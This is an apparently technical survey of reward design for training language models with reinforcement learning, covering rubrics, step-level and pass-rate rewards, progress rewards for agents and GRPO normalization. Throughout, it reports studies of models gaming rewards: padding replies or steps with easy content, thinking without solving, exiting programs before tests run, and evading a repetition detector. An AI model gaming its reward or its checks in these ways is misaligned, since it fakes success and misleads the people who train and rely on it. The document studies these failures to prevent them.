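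The first part prevents a different kind of avoidance, in which a model answers wrongly on purpose. Without it, a model that is right 30 percent of the time and reports a confidence of 0.3 earns 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 on average, while a model that deliberately answers wrongly and reports a confidence of 0 earns 1. With α = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate failure still earns 1. For any α above 1, the expected reward for honest attempts always rises with accuracy.

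With this reward, the small model's accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 43 to 69 percent, and the share of answerable questions that passed the threshold rose from 47 to about 80 percent. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not apply to confidence that a model states in words.

### Checklists as rewards

Many requests, such as medical questions that need a long explanation, have no single right answer. A designer can instead write a *rubric*, a checklist of things a good reply should contain, and have another language model, the judge, check each item. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on such scores and points out that checking a single correct answer is the special case of a rubric with one item. A common formula, which *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses, is

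R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … ),

where sₖ is 1 if the reply meets item k and 0 otherwise, and wₖ is the weight of that item.

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, and the medicines interact dangerously. The rubric gives 5 points for identifying the interaction and 1 point each for eight easier items, such as saying what each medicine is for, suggesting the user ask a pharmacist and using clear headings. A reply that meets every easy item but misses the interaction could hurt the user, yet it scores 8/13, or 0.62. A short reply that identifies the interaction and meets two easy items scores only 7/13, or 0.54.

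The designer can correct this by raising the weight of the essential item, making it mandatory so that a reply without it scores zero, or multiplying its score by the share of easy items met.

| Scoring rule | Eight easy items, interaction missed | Two easy items, interaction found | Two easy items, interaction missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction worth 5 points | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.15 |
| Interaction worth 9 points | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.12 |
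| Interaction mandatory, worth 5 points | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Interaction score × share of easy items | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

If the essential item's weight is above 8, the total for the easy items, any reply that includes it scores higher than any reply that doesn't. Better replies still score higher than worse ones among those that miss the interaction, so the model can learn from a group made up entirely of such replies. If the item is mandatory or the item scores are multiplied together, every reply in that group gets the same failing score.

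However, a large weight doesn't remove every reason to skip the hard part. If replies have a length limit and working out the interaction leaves no room for four easy items, attempting it raises the expected score only when the chance of success is above 4/9 with a weight of 9, or 4/5 with a weight of 5. If the essential item is mandatory or the item scores are multiplied together, any chance of success is enough, because a reply without that item scores zero.

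That is also the main danger of mandatory items. If a wrong claim and an honest "I'm not sure" both score zero, the model can only gain by guessing, as on the exams that Kalai and colleagues criticize. A rubric for a risky claim therefore needs a separate penalty for getting it wrong. If the right interaction earns 3 points and a wrong one loses 6, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above 6/9, or about 67 percent.

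A reward that multiplies scores can also use an essential score between 0 and 1, as OpenAI's safety score does. A reply that warns of a possible interaction without naming it might get 0.5. This gives the model something to learn from before it can find the interaction, but it also makes the vague warning a safe alternative. Naming a specific interaction would then raise the expected score only if the model were right more than half the time.

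### How models game rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A judge may give credit for rubric items that a reply doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly while the rubric itself rewards worse replies.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models not used in training graded the same replies against the same rubrics. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the rubric items that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and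 28 percent and showed no upward trend.

The most common error, about a third of 53,447 cases, was crediting an item that required two things when the reply contained only one. For example, an item might require the reply to name an interaction and explain what to do about it, and the judge might accept general advice. A model can then get full credit while leaving out the hard half. Splitting the item would at least limit the credit to the half the model completed, and the designer could give the hard half more weight.

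The second problem persisted with a better judge. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel models preferred the trained model's reply over the original model's on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when they judged overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

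The likely reason is that items rewarding a reply for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, made up 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight. Items that depended on the reply being accurate or leaving something out made up only 8.6 percent. During training, the share of items met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent for the first kind and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent for the second. The replies also became longer and contained more false claims.

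This is good evidence that models learn to add easy content instead of improving their answers. It is weaker evidence that models skip essential items, because the researchers sorted items by type and not by difficulty. They also trained only one model for each main setting, and their explanation rests on correlations. They leave testing whether different weights or added penalties would help to future work.

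In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) give a judge known biases to see when a model starts to exploit them and how easily it finds each one. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair defects in the rubric before training starts.

*Rubric Dropout* instead leaves out a random selection of items at each training step, so the checklist keeps changing. The paper measures gaming by comparing the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from a different model family, on questions unlike those used in training. A designer who combines this method with an essential item should exempt that item from removal. Otherwise, a reply that misses the dangerous interaction can earn full marks whenever the checklist omits it.

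## Scoring reasoning by steps and programs by tests passed

Many tasks in mathematics and programming need no rubric because a verifier can check the result. But if the reward is only pass or fail, most of GRPO's groups on a hard task can contain only failed attempts, and the model learns nothing from those groups.

If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p and a group contains G attempts, the probability that they all fail is

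P(all fail) = (1 − p)^G.

With p = 0.05 and G = 8, this is 0.95⁸, or 66 percent. Doubling the group to 16 attempts only lowers it to 44 percent, and getting below 10 percent takes 45 attempts, or 230 if p is 0.01.

The average success rate across tasks can hide the problem. If a model solves half the tasks 10 percent of the time and never solves the rest, its average is still 5 percent, but 72 percent of its groups of eight contain no success. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, no group gives any signal. A designer should therefore estimate p for each task.

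In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on programming problems. With a pass/fail reward, all attempts in a group received the same reward in typically 60 to 70 percent of groups, including those in which every attempt succeeded. Partial credit can recover some of those groups by scoring either the steps of a solution or the individual tests that a program passes.

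### Adding up scores for reasoning steps

A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step of a written solution, while an *outcome reward model* scores only the finished solution. Some process reward models learn from people's judgements of individual steps. Others learn from automatic labels, made by having a helper model complete the solution several times from a given step. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used eight completions and labelled a step correct if at least one reached the right answer.

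They then trained small models on mathematics problems. The reward was the sum of the step scores, each between 0 and 1, plus 5 points for a correct final answer. Suppose a problem takes three easy steps and one decisive step, and every good step scores 0.95. A complete solution earns 4 × 0.95 + 5 = 8.8 points, while a response with ten easy steps and no decisive step earns 9.5. The model could also write the ten easy steps and then solve the problem, but its responses have a length limit, and the decisive step is most likely to go wrong.

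A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to do this. When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, it wrote steps such as "Establish formula" and "Plug numbers into formula", which scored above 0.9 even though they only named the work without doing it. It then wrote steps of a single word or emoji, which scored only 0.1 to 0.2 each but still added to the total. The whole response earned 146 points, and a correct answer could have contributed only 5 of them.

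Training on correct answers alone raised the model's accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 24.9 percent to 30.6 percent. With the raw step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training data.

Gao and colleagues proposed two fixes. The first, *Clip*, chooses a threshold η and replaces each step score r with

min(r − η, 0).

A good step then earns nothing and a bad one loses points, so padding can't raise the total. The second, *Delta*, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own:

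rₖ − rₖ₊₁.

The last step earns no step reward, and the one before it earns its full score. The step rewards from step k onwards add up to rₖ, the score of step k, because the other terms cancel. The total reward credited to each step therefore depends on its own score and on whether the final answer is right, however many steps follow. A constant penalty per step was less reliable, because in tests on artificial solutions it could still rank repetition above a correct solution.

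With both fixes, accuracy was 31.4 percent, less than a point higher than with training on correct answers alone. The fixes prevented the damage, but on this model the step scores added little. Clip also slightly penalizes failed attempts. If a failed decisive step loses 0.5 points and a correct answer earns 5, trying breaks even when the probability of success is 0.5/5.5, or about 9 percent.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

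When a process reward model can give negative scores, the model being trained can lose reward by attempting the hard part. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show this in *Stop Summation* with a solution from their training runs. The model was asked to rotate a complex number around a point, and it wrote three steps of thinking and six steps of solution, some of them wrong. The table gives each step's score and two ways of turning the scores into credit.

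| Step | Score | Sum of scores from here on | Worst-step credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4, solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

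The third column shows the credit each step would usually get in reinforcement learning, without discounting. The three thinking steps get positive credit and all six solution steps get negative credit, so training makes thinking more likely and solving less likely. The solution steps add up to −0.17, so the model would have earned slightly more by stopping after its thinking. Cheng and colleagues describe this failure, a clear case of avoidance in a language model, as "only thinking, not solving". Their runs with summed scores collapsed at training step 25.

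Their alternative credits every step up to and including the worst one with the worst step's score, and later steps with zero. In practice they use a smooth version that multiplies each score by a weight:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + e^(−r₂/T) + …).

The lower a score, the larger its weight. With the small value T = 0.1 that they used, the worst step dominates the total.

Scoring an attempt by its worst step stops the model from gaining by padding, since extra good steps can't improve the worst one, but it doesn't remove the incentive to stop early. In the example, the three thinking steps alone have a worst score of 0.75, while the full attempt has −0.70. A correct solution would still contain the thinking step that scored 0.75, so its worst score couldn't exceed 0.75. Solving the problem therefore gains nothing and failing loses 1.45, so the attempt isn't worthwhile however likely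 it is to succeed. With an extra point for a verified correct answer, solving gains at most 1 point, and the break-even probability is at least 1.45/2.45, or 59 percent.

In the experiments, worst-step scoring delayed the failure but did not prevent it. Runs that relied only on step scores trained well at first, but in one run, around training step 270, the model began answering with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. The same problem appeared in every such run. The process reward model reads from left to right, so it can give a harmless opening a high score regardless of whether anything follows. Adding a reward for correct answers on only about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable.

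Cheng and colleagues also report better final results from this mixture. On five mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 53.3 percent with the mixture and 48.3 percent with either step scores or correct answers alone. (The paper prints 49.3 for step scores alone, but the five results average 48.3.) Almost all the difference comes from one test of 40 competition problems. On the other four, the averages are 46.0 for the mixture, 45.4 for step scores and 45.3 for correct answers. Speed is the more convincing benefit, because runs with step scores needed about 30 percent as many training steps to match the accuracy of a run without them. All these results come from the best version saved during training, so a designer who uses step scores alone has to stop before the collapse.

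### Rewarding a change in the chance of success

The automatic labels that Gao and colleagues used measure whether a solution can still succeed from a given point. A trivial step leaves that chance as it was, so a model whose prospects are good can collect a high score again for every sentence it adds. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, instead reward the change:

step reward = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it.

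A step that raises the solution's chance of success earns a positive reward even if the solution later fails, and a step that lowers that chance earns a negative reward even if the solution is still likely to succeed. A step that only restates the question earns about 0.

The chance of success has to be measured for a particular model. Using the model being trained adds nothing, because a policy-gradient method already computes how much each step changes that chance from the final rewards, so the update is the same. Setlur and colleagues therefore use a second policy, which they call the *prover*. They multiply the step reward by a weight α and add the result to the trained model's own expected final reward.

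Step rewards are near zero when the prover is too weak, because its chance of success stays near zero before and after every step, and when it is too strong, because it can recover from any mistake. One useful prover makes K attempts with the original model and keeps the best. If the original model succeeds with probability q from some point, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)^K. Suppose a good step raises q from 0.05 to 0.15. With K = 4, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.19 to 0.48, so the step's reward is 0.29. With K = 64, it rises only from 0.96 to almost 1, so the reward is 0.04.

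This prover is no help when q is zero, the difficulty that Prakash and Buvanesh met on their star-shaped graphs.

Setlur and colleagues trained networks to predict these changes for Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Compared with reinforcement learning on an outcome reward model, their method needed only a fifth to a sixth as many samples and raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points. Earlier automatic process reward models had gained only 1 or 2 percent. Some of the trained models also solved problems that the starting model could not solve in a very large number of attempts.

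With a change-based reward, padding no longer adds reward, but answering "Thank you." would still get about 0 step reward, while a poor attempt at the hard part could get less. The reward for a correct final answer makes the attempt worthwhile, so the designer has to keep α small enough for that reward to matter.

### Counting the tests that a program passes

The usual verifier for programs already contains many smaller checks. If a program passes k of a problem's K tests, the designer can give a *binary reward*, which is 1 when k = K and 0 otherwise, or a *pass-rate reward* of k/K.

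In 2025, the team that built DeepCoder, an openly released 14-billion-parameter coding model, decided against rewarding it for the share of tests passed. They warned that a model might learn to print the answers to the public tests or to pass only the simple edge cases.

Li, Liu and colleagues compared the two rewards in a controlled experiment in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026). They trained three models on 3,521 competition-style problems for 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem. They used GRPO, and on one model they also tested RLOO, which compares each program's reward with the average of the other fifteen and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The test set contained 403 other problems. In the table, pass@1 is the chance that one program passes every test, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one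 of sixteen does.

| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass-rate reward led early in training for the DeepSeek model with GRPO, but the binary reward caught up. At the end, pass@1 was about the same with either reward, except for Qwen3-4B, which did better with the binary reward. Pass@16 was lower with the pass-rate reward in all four comparisons, though only by about two points, or about eight problems.

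Partial credit also did not make new problems solvable. In the first of these comparisons, the two versions of the DeepSeek model had the same result on 97 percent of the training problems. Both solved 2,650 and both failed 774. Just one version solved each of the remaining 97.

### Why the extra signal did not help

The pass-rate reward did provide more information. Among groups whose rewards were not all equal, 77.5 percent had at least three different values. Li and colleagues therefore checked whether the updates pointed towards correct programs.

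They took 392 problems on which an early version of the model had produced no fully correct program, and obtained a correct one for each from a stronger model. They then applied one small update, based on the model's own failed programs, and measured how much more probable the correct program became:

Δ = log P(correct program after the update) − log P(correct program before it).

The update changed the probability of the correct program by close to zero. Adding a rewritten correct program to the group before the update clearly raised that probability. The change was so small without it because updates based on single failed programs sometimes made the correct program more likely and sometimes less likely, and these effects largely cancelled within a group.

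In one of their examples, a program must compute the product of all the numbers in a grid except one, modulo 12,345. One program multiplies everything together and then divides. It passes 84 percent of the tests but runs out of time on the rest. Another takes the right approach but contains a mistake and passes fewer tests. The pass-rate reward reinforces the first and discourages the second, although the second is closer to a correct solution.

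To estimate how common this is, Li and colleagues had a language model compare each failed program with the correct one. The model sorted the failures into near misses and programs with a fundamental flaw, such as the wrong algorithm, a method that is too slow, or a trick that works only on some tests. On 57 percent of the 392 problems, at least one fundamentally flawed program had a positive advantage while a near miss had a negative one. This share fell to between 21.5 and 42 percent with other instructions or a different judging model.

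The experiment shows that the share of tests passed poorly predicts full correctness. It doesn't by itself prove that the model avoided the difficult part, because a slow program may be its best attempt at the whole problem, and the researchers didn't track whether slow programs became more common during training.

A pass-rate reward can still give a model an incentive to avoid the harder approach. Suppose the model can write the slow program and be certain of scoring 0.84, or try a faster algorithm that passes every test with probability p and otherwise fails them all. Under the pass-rate reward, the faster algorithm is the better choice only if p is above 0.84. If a faulty version would still pass 40 percent of the tests, the threshold falls to 0.44/0.6, or about 0.73. Under the binary reward, the slow program earns nothing, so the faster algorithm is better if it has any chance of success.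 Unlike the robot at the gap, the model may be able to attempt the hard inputs without risking its reward for the easy ones, for example by adding a special case that leaves the rest of the code unchanged.

### Giving rare successes more weight

Wang and colleagues argue that the pass rate fails as a reward because most tests are easy. On 53 percent of the problems in one large collection, Qwen3-8B passed more than 90 percent of the tests at least four times in five before training. A program can therefore beat its group's average more readily by passing a few more easy tests than by passing a hard one.

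Their method, VeRPO, gives test j the weight

wⱼ = e^(−2ρⱼ) / (Nⱼ + δ),

where ρⱼ is the share of the group's programs that pass the test, Nⱼ is roughly the number of tests with a similar pass rate, and δ is a small constant. The numerator favours hard tests, and the denominator stops a crowd of easy tests from outvoting them.

In their example, a problem has 100 easy tests, which 95 percent of programs pass, and 10 hard ones, which 20 percent pass. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones. Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

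| Reward | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 | 0 |
| Pass rate | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.8 |
| VeRPO | 0.14 | 0.41 |

Program A still scores higher with difficulty weights alone, because each easy test counts for less but there are ten times as many of them. Only the full formula ranks B first. B fails half of the easy tests, so whether it is closer to a solution depends on the problem.

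VeRPO combines this score with a separate reward for passing all tests. In the main experiments, the model had up to four attempts at each problem and could read the test results after each one. The next table shows how often it solved problems from the contest site Codeforces.

| Reward | Codeforces problems solved |
|---|---|
| Binary reward with GRPO | 31.6% |
| Pass rate alone | 29.4% |
| VeRPO's weighted tests alone | 37.6% |
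| VeRPO without any partial credit | 34.7% |
| VeRPO with plain pass rates | 35.8% |
| Full VeRPO | 40.4% |

Plain pass rates alone did worse than the binary reward, in line with what Li and colleagues found. The full method gained 8.8 points over GRPO, but 3.1 of those came from changes that involve no partial credit, such as giving a bonus for solving the problem in fewer attempts and not dividing by the standard deviation. The weighted tests added the other 5.8 (the figures are rounded). These gains were on Codeforces, the most favourable benchmark. When the model was trained and scored on a single attempt per problem, VeRPO's average lead over the binary reward across six benchmarks was 1.3 points.

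Li and colleagues had also tried weighting tests by difficulty, using three fixed levels set before training, but without success. VeRPO recalculates its weights from each group and keeps a separate reward for full correctness. Either difference could explain VeRPO's better result, as could the repeated attempts.

### Partial credit first, full correctness later

The strongest evidence in favour of pass rates comes from an experiment that used them only briefly. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a benchmark that tests whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to do something it could not do at all. Part of DELTA is based on Manufactoria, a puzzle game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a small programming language for the game, so no model could have seen solutions written in it.

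In one family of puzzles, the program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles even with 128 attempts at each. The researchers trained it on 742 of them in three ways:

- With the binary reward, it learned nothing.
- With the pass-rate reward, its score rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off. Fewer than 0.01 percent of its programs passed every test.
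- With the pass-rate reward first and the binary reward afterwards, full solutions stayed below 1 percent for about 450 steps. The success rate then jumped to nearly 100 percent.

The plateau in the second run resembles stopping after the easy part. When a task has only two possible answers, a program can earn a lot of credit without solving anything. For example, if half of the test tapes should be rejected, a program that rejects every tape scores 0.5.

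A rough calculation suggests why the switch to a binary reward worked. Each update used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts each, or 768 programs. If 0.01 percent of programs are correct, a success appears about once in 13 updates. If the first phase raises that to 0.5 percent, nearly four appear per update on average, and the binary reward can reinforce them. In this scheme, partial credit only has to bring the model close enough to find a solution by chance.

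A model with 14 billion parameters showed the same sudden jump on these puzzles. A short pass-rate phase also made training faster and steadier on a different family of puzzles that the small model could occasionally solve from the start. But on a harder family, the pass rate rose a little and levelled off, and no program ever passed every test. Practice on easier puzzles could replace the pass-rate phase, but only if those puzzles also involved matching patterns. Puzzles of similar difficulty about comparing numbers didn't help.

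Li and colleagues tried the same sequence on competition problems, with pass rates for the first 256 updates and the binary reward for the remaining 512. Their model scored 40.6 percent, the same as with the binary reward throughout. This is compatible with the Manufactoria result because their model could already solve many of the problems, so it could learn from the binary reward from the start. The Manufactoria puzzles also share one method, so a single success can teach the model how to solve the others, whereas competition problems require many different algorithms. Sun and colleagues warn that a model trained on a large mixed collection is less likely to practise any one hard problem often enough.

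If a model never succeeds on a narrow set of related tasks, its designer therefore has good reason to start with partial credit and remove it later. If the model already solves a fair share of a varied set of tasks, rewarding plain pass rates is unlikely to help, and weighted pass rates need to be compared with the binary reward.

### Credit before any test passes

A weak model may fail every test, so even the pass rate is always zero. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, found that in about a quarter of failures the program printed nothing, sometimes because it computed the answer and never displayed it. They give credit in stages:

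| What the program does | Functional score |
|---|---|
| Has a syntax error | 0 |
| Is valid Python | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes k of T tests | 0.6 + 0.4 × k/T |

The total reward is 0.6 times this score plus 0.4 times a security score, which is 1 if an automatic scan finds nothing wrong. A program that only prints "hello" earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 out of 1. A serious attempt that crashes earns 0.52. If every failed attempt crashed, the model would have to succeed more than half the time for serious attempts to earn more on average than printing "hello". If failed attempts still print something, they also earn 0.76, and the model loses nothing by trying. The designer could reduce the risk by lowering the credit for printing, or by withdrawing it once most programs run.

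The evidence for this scheme is weak. After training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote valid Python for 60 percent of 20 test prompts, up from 45 percent, and its code passed at least one test on one prompt, up from none. Two other versions trained by reinforcement learning wrote valid Python less often than the starting model. The study did not compare the scheme with a binary reward. The reported average reward of 0.41 also doesn't fit the formula, which gives at least 0.47 when 60 percent of programs are valid and the scan finds no problems. Sijwali and Saha call the work a pilot study.

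*DHRCL* (2026) builds the stages into the training schedule instead. It argues that a fixed mixture of rewards ignores the order of the requirements, since a program must be valid before it can run and run before it can be correct. It shifts the emphasis among the rewards over three phases and uses results on held-out problems to decide when each phase ends.

### Passing every test without solving the problem

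Rewarding only completion avoids the incentives above, but it gives full reward to anything the verifier accepts. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model being trained on coding tasks had learned to exit a program before all of its tests had run, which the training system counted as success. A model that can't solve a problem honestly has more incentive to look for such exploits when partial solutions receive no reward.

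Verifiers for mathematics have similar gaps. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, which combined step scores with a reward for correct answers, the verifier began to accept long and highly repetitive responses as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers then used a program to detect repetition and gave no reward to the responses it caught, but the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program missed.

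## Paying language-model agents for progress on long tasks

A language-model agent can spend dozens of turns on one task, running a command, reading the output and deciding what to do next. *Tev* provides 1,170 practice tasks of this kind, in fields such as data engineering, security and mathematics. Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, solved only 3.2 percent of them before training. It filled its context window (the amount of text it can work with at once) before submitting anything in about half of its attempts. With so few successes, many groups of attempts contained only failures, so the researchers added a reward for progress.

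### Credit limited by the weakest prerequisite

Scoring progress requires a standard for judging half-finished solutions. The researchers therefore built each task backwards from a correct result. A program generates that result, such as a clean sales database, and then damages the input files in known ways, for example by duplicating some records and deleting others. This lets a scoring program compare the agent's files with the correct ones after every turn.

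Each task has several parts, typically eight, and each part gets a score from 0 to 1. The credit for a part is the lowest score among that part and everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. The progress score Φ is the weighted sum of these credits:

Φ = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

Here mₖ is the credit for part k, and the weights wₖ add up to 1.

Suppose a task has four parts, each depending on the one before: the table layout (weight 0.2), the sales records (0.3), the monthly totals (0.3) and a summary (0.2). An agent gets three parts right but leaves out the sales records, which are the messiest part. A plain weighted sum gives it 0.7. The prerequisite rule gives it 0.2, because the totals and the summary depend on the missing records. If the agent gets half of the records right, the plain sum is 0.85 and the rule gives 0.6.

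The rule stops an agent from skipping a hard part and earning credit for easier later parts, which a rubric with independent items would allow. An agent can still do the easy early parts and then give up.

The researchers also tried 14 ways of cheating on each task, such as submitting empty files or copying the input, and kept the task only if every attempt scored 0. An agent that overwrites correct work loses the credit for it.

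### When the higher-scoring policy finishes less

The reward for one attempt is

R = (1 if it passes, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × final progress.

The agent passes only if it submits its work and the verifier accepts it. A pass earns 1.25 and a failure earns at most 0.25, so a pass always scores higher. Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward keeps the final potential so that failures can earn different amounts.

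This ranking of attempts doesn't carry over to policies, which produce a mix of passes and failures. Suppose policy A passes 10 percent of the time, and its failed attempts reach an average progress of 0.95. Policy B passes 25 percent of the time, but its failed attempts reach an average of only 0.10.

- A earns 0.10 × 1.25 + 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.339 on average.
- B earns 0.25 × 1.25 + 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.331 on average.

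A therefore has the higher reward, although it completes fewer than half as many tasks as B.

The researchers worked out how large such a reversal can be. The extreme case is a less successful policy whose failures all end at progress 1, compared with a more successful one whose failures all end at 0. If the less successful policy passes with probability p, it can earn more only when the gap in pass rates is below

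0.25(1 − p) / 1.25 = 0.2(1 − p).

The gap must therefore always be below 0.2, and below 0.18 for policy A. The partial-credit bound from an earlier section would give 0.25. The bound here is tighter because every pass also earns the full progress credit.

A limit of 20 percentage points offers little protection on tasks that a model rarely completes. A policy that never passes but always ends at progress 0.95 earns 0.2375, which is more than the 0.225 earned by a policy that passes 18 percent of the time and makes no progress in its other attempts. For a weight λ, the limit is λ/(1 + λ), so a weight of 0.05 would keep the gap below 5 points. The researchers used 0.25 throughout without tuning it. They note that they judge their models by pass rates, so any such distortion would show up in the results.

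### What the progress reward added

The researchers compared several rewards on Qwen3.5-9B, a smaller model, and tested the resulting models on 18 long computing and mathematics tasks. The mean score in the table includes the benchmark's own partial credit. The last column gives the share of tasks that the model solved in at least one of five attempts.

| Training reward | Mean score | Attempts that solved the task | Solved in five attempts |
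|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Completion only | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Progress level, paid at every turn | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Change in progress, all turns compared together | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Change in progress, each turn compared separately | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.11 |

The full method, in the bottom row, has a mean score 0.04 higher than completion reward alone, but its share of successful attempts is only 0.01 higher. With 18 tasks, the difference between 0.06 and 0.11 is about one task. The table is therefore better evidence that the progress reward increased progress than that it increased completion. Training also improved larger models, including the 27-billion-parameter one, which went from succeeding in 12 percent of attempts on these tasks to 16 percent. But the comparison with completion reward alone covers only the smaller model,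 so it is unclear how much of that gain came from the progress reward.

In the third row, the agent received its current progress score as a reward at every turn, so a turn that left a nearly finished workspace unchanged was rewarded almost as much as one that improved it. Attempts became longer, and more of them ran out of context before submitting. This resembles the boat that circled to hit the same targets, but rewarding the same progress repeatedly may not be the only cause, because this version of the reward also gave an action no credit for progress in later turns.

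How the trainer compares turns can also discourage late steps. Suppose an attempt gains 0.2 of progress in each of four turns. The gains from each turn to the end are then 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5. If the trainer compares every turn with that average, the last two turns score below it, although they achieved as much as the first two. This matters for avoidance because the hard part of a long task often comes late. The full method instead compares each turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts.

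Training with progress rewards also took fewer GPU-hours per update, 9.0 compared with 16.7 for completion reward only. The trainer discards groups in which every reward is the same and samples new ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Why a smaller weight may change nothing

Reducing the weight on progress to discourage policies like A has no effect in a group where every attempt fails. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the weight, as it did for the robots at the edge of the gap.

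Write the reward of attempt i in such a group as

Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ,

where C is what every failure earns, sᵢ is the partial credit before weighting and λ is its weight. The group's mean reward is C + λs̄, where s̄ is the average partial credit. Its standard deviation is λσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the partial credit. The advantage is then

Aᵢ = λ(sᵢ − s̄) / (λσ + ε) ≈ (sᵢ − s̄) / σ.

The weight λ cancels as long as λσ is much larger than the small constant ε. For four failed attempts with progress of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, whether the weight is 0.25 or 0.0025. With ε at one millionth, a common setting, the advantages would shrink much only if the weight were also close to a millionth.

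The weight does matter once an attempt passes. If one attempt passes under *Tev*'s reward and three fail with progress scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the pass gets 1.73 and the failures get −0.68, −0.58 and −0.48. The pass dominates the update, and a smaller weight would bring the values for the three failures even closer together.

### A bonus that ended in complete failure

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, studied how rewarding progress affects training. The agents played ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They earned 10 points for completing a chore and 0 for failing. At every step, the agent also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and the state of a container. A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1, and the agent received λ times the change in that score since the previous step. With λ at 0.1, these bonuses total at most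 0.1 per episode, a hundredth of the reward for success.

The table shows the average success rate near the end of training for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Bonus | Divides by the standard deviation | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 49.5% |
| Weight 0.1 | Yes | 1.0% |
| Weight 0.03 | Yes | 0.0% |
| Weight 0.01 | Yes | 1.0% |
| Weight 0.1 | No | 51.6% |
| None | No | 52.6% |
| Weight 0.1, all-fail groups left out | Yes | 39.6% |
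| Random bonus with the same variance | Yes | 23.4% |

In the collapsed runs, the model's prediction accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent while its success rate fell to nearly zero, and episodes ran to the 50-step limit. Familiar situations are easy to predict, and the model learned to stay in them, which kept it from completing chores. As a result, there were more groups in which every attempt failed. In those groups the bonus was the main source of differences in reward, so the pressure towards predictable behavior grew. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprise wouldn't simply stay in a dark room.

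The size of the advantages confirms the cancellation. They reached about 7 to 9 in either direction at all three weights, with no trend. Values this large are possible because the trainer compared individual steps, up to 200 in each group, instead of whole attempts. Without the division, the advantages were about 0.1. Because the game also penalized invalid actions, the weight cancels only when the bonus varies much more than that penalty within the group.

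Removing the division from the start restored normal performance, but the bonus still added nothing. In a later test on 140 games, the model trained without the division solved 52.9 percent with the bonus and 57.9 percent without it.

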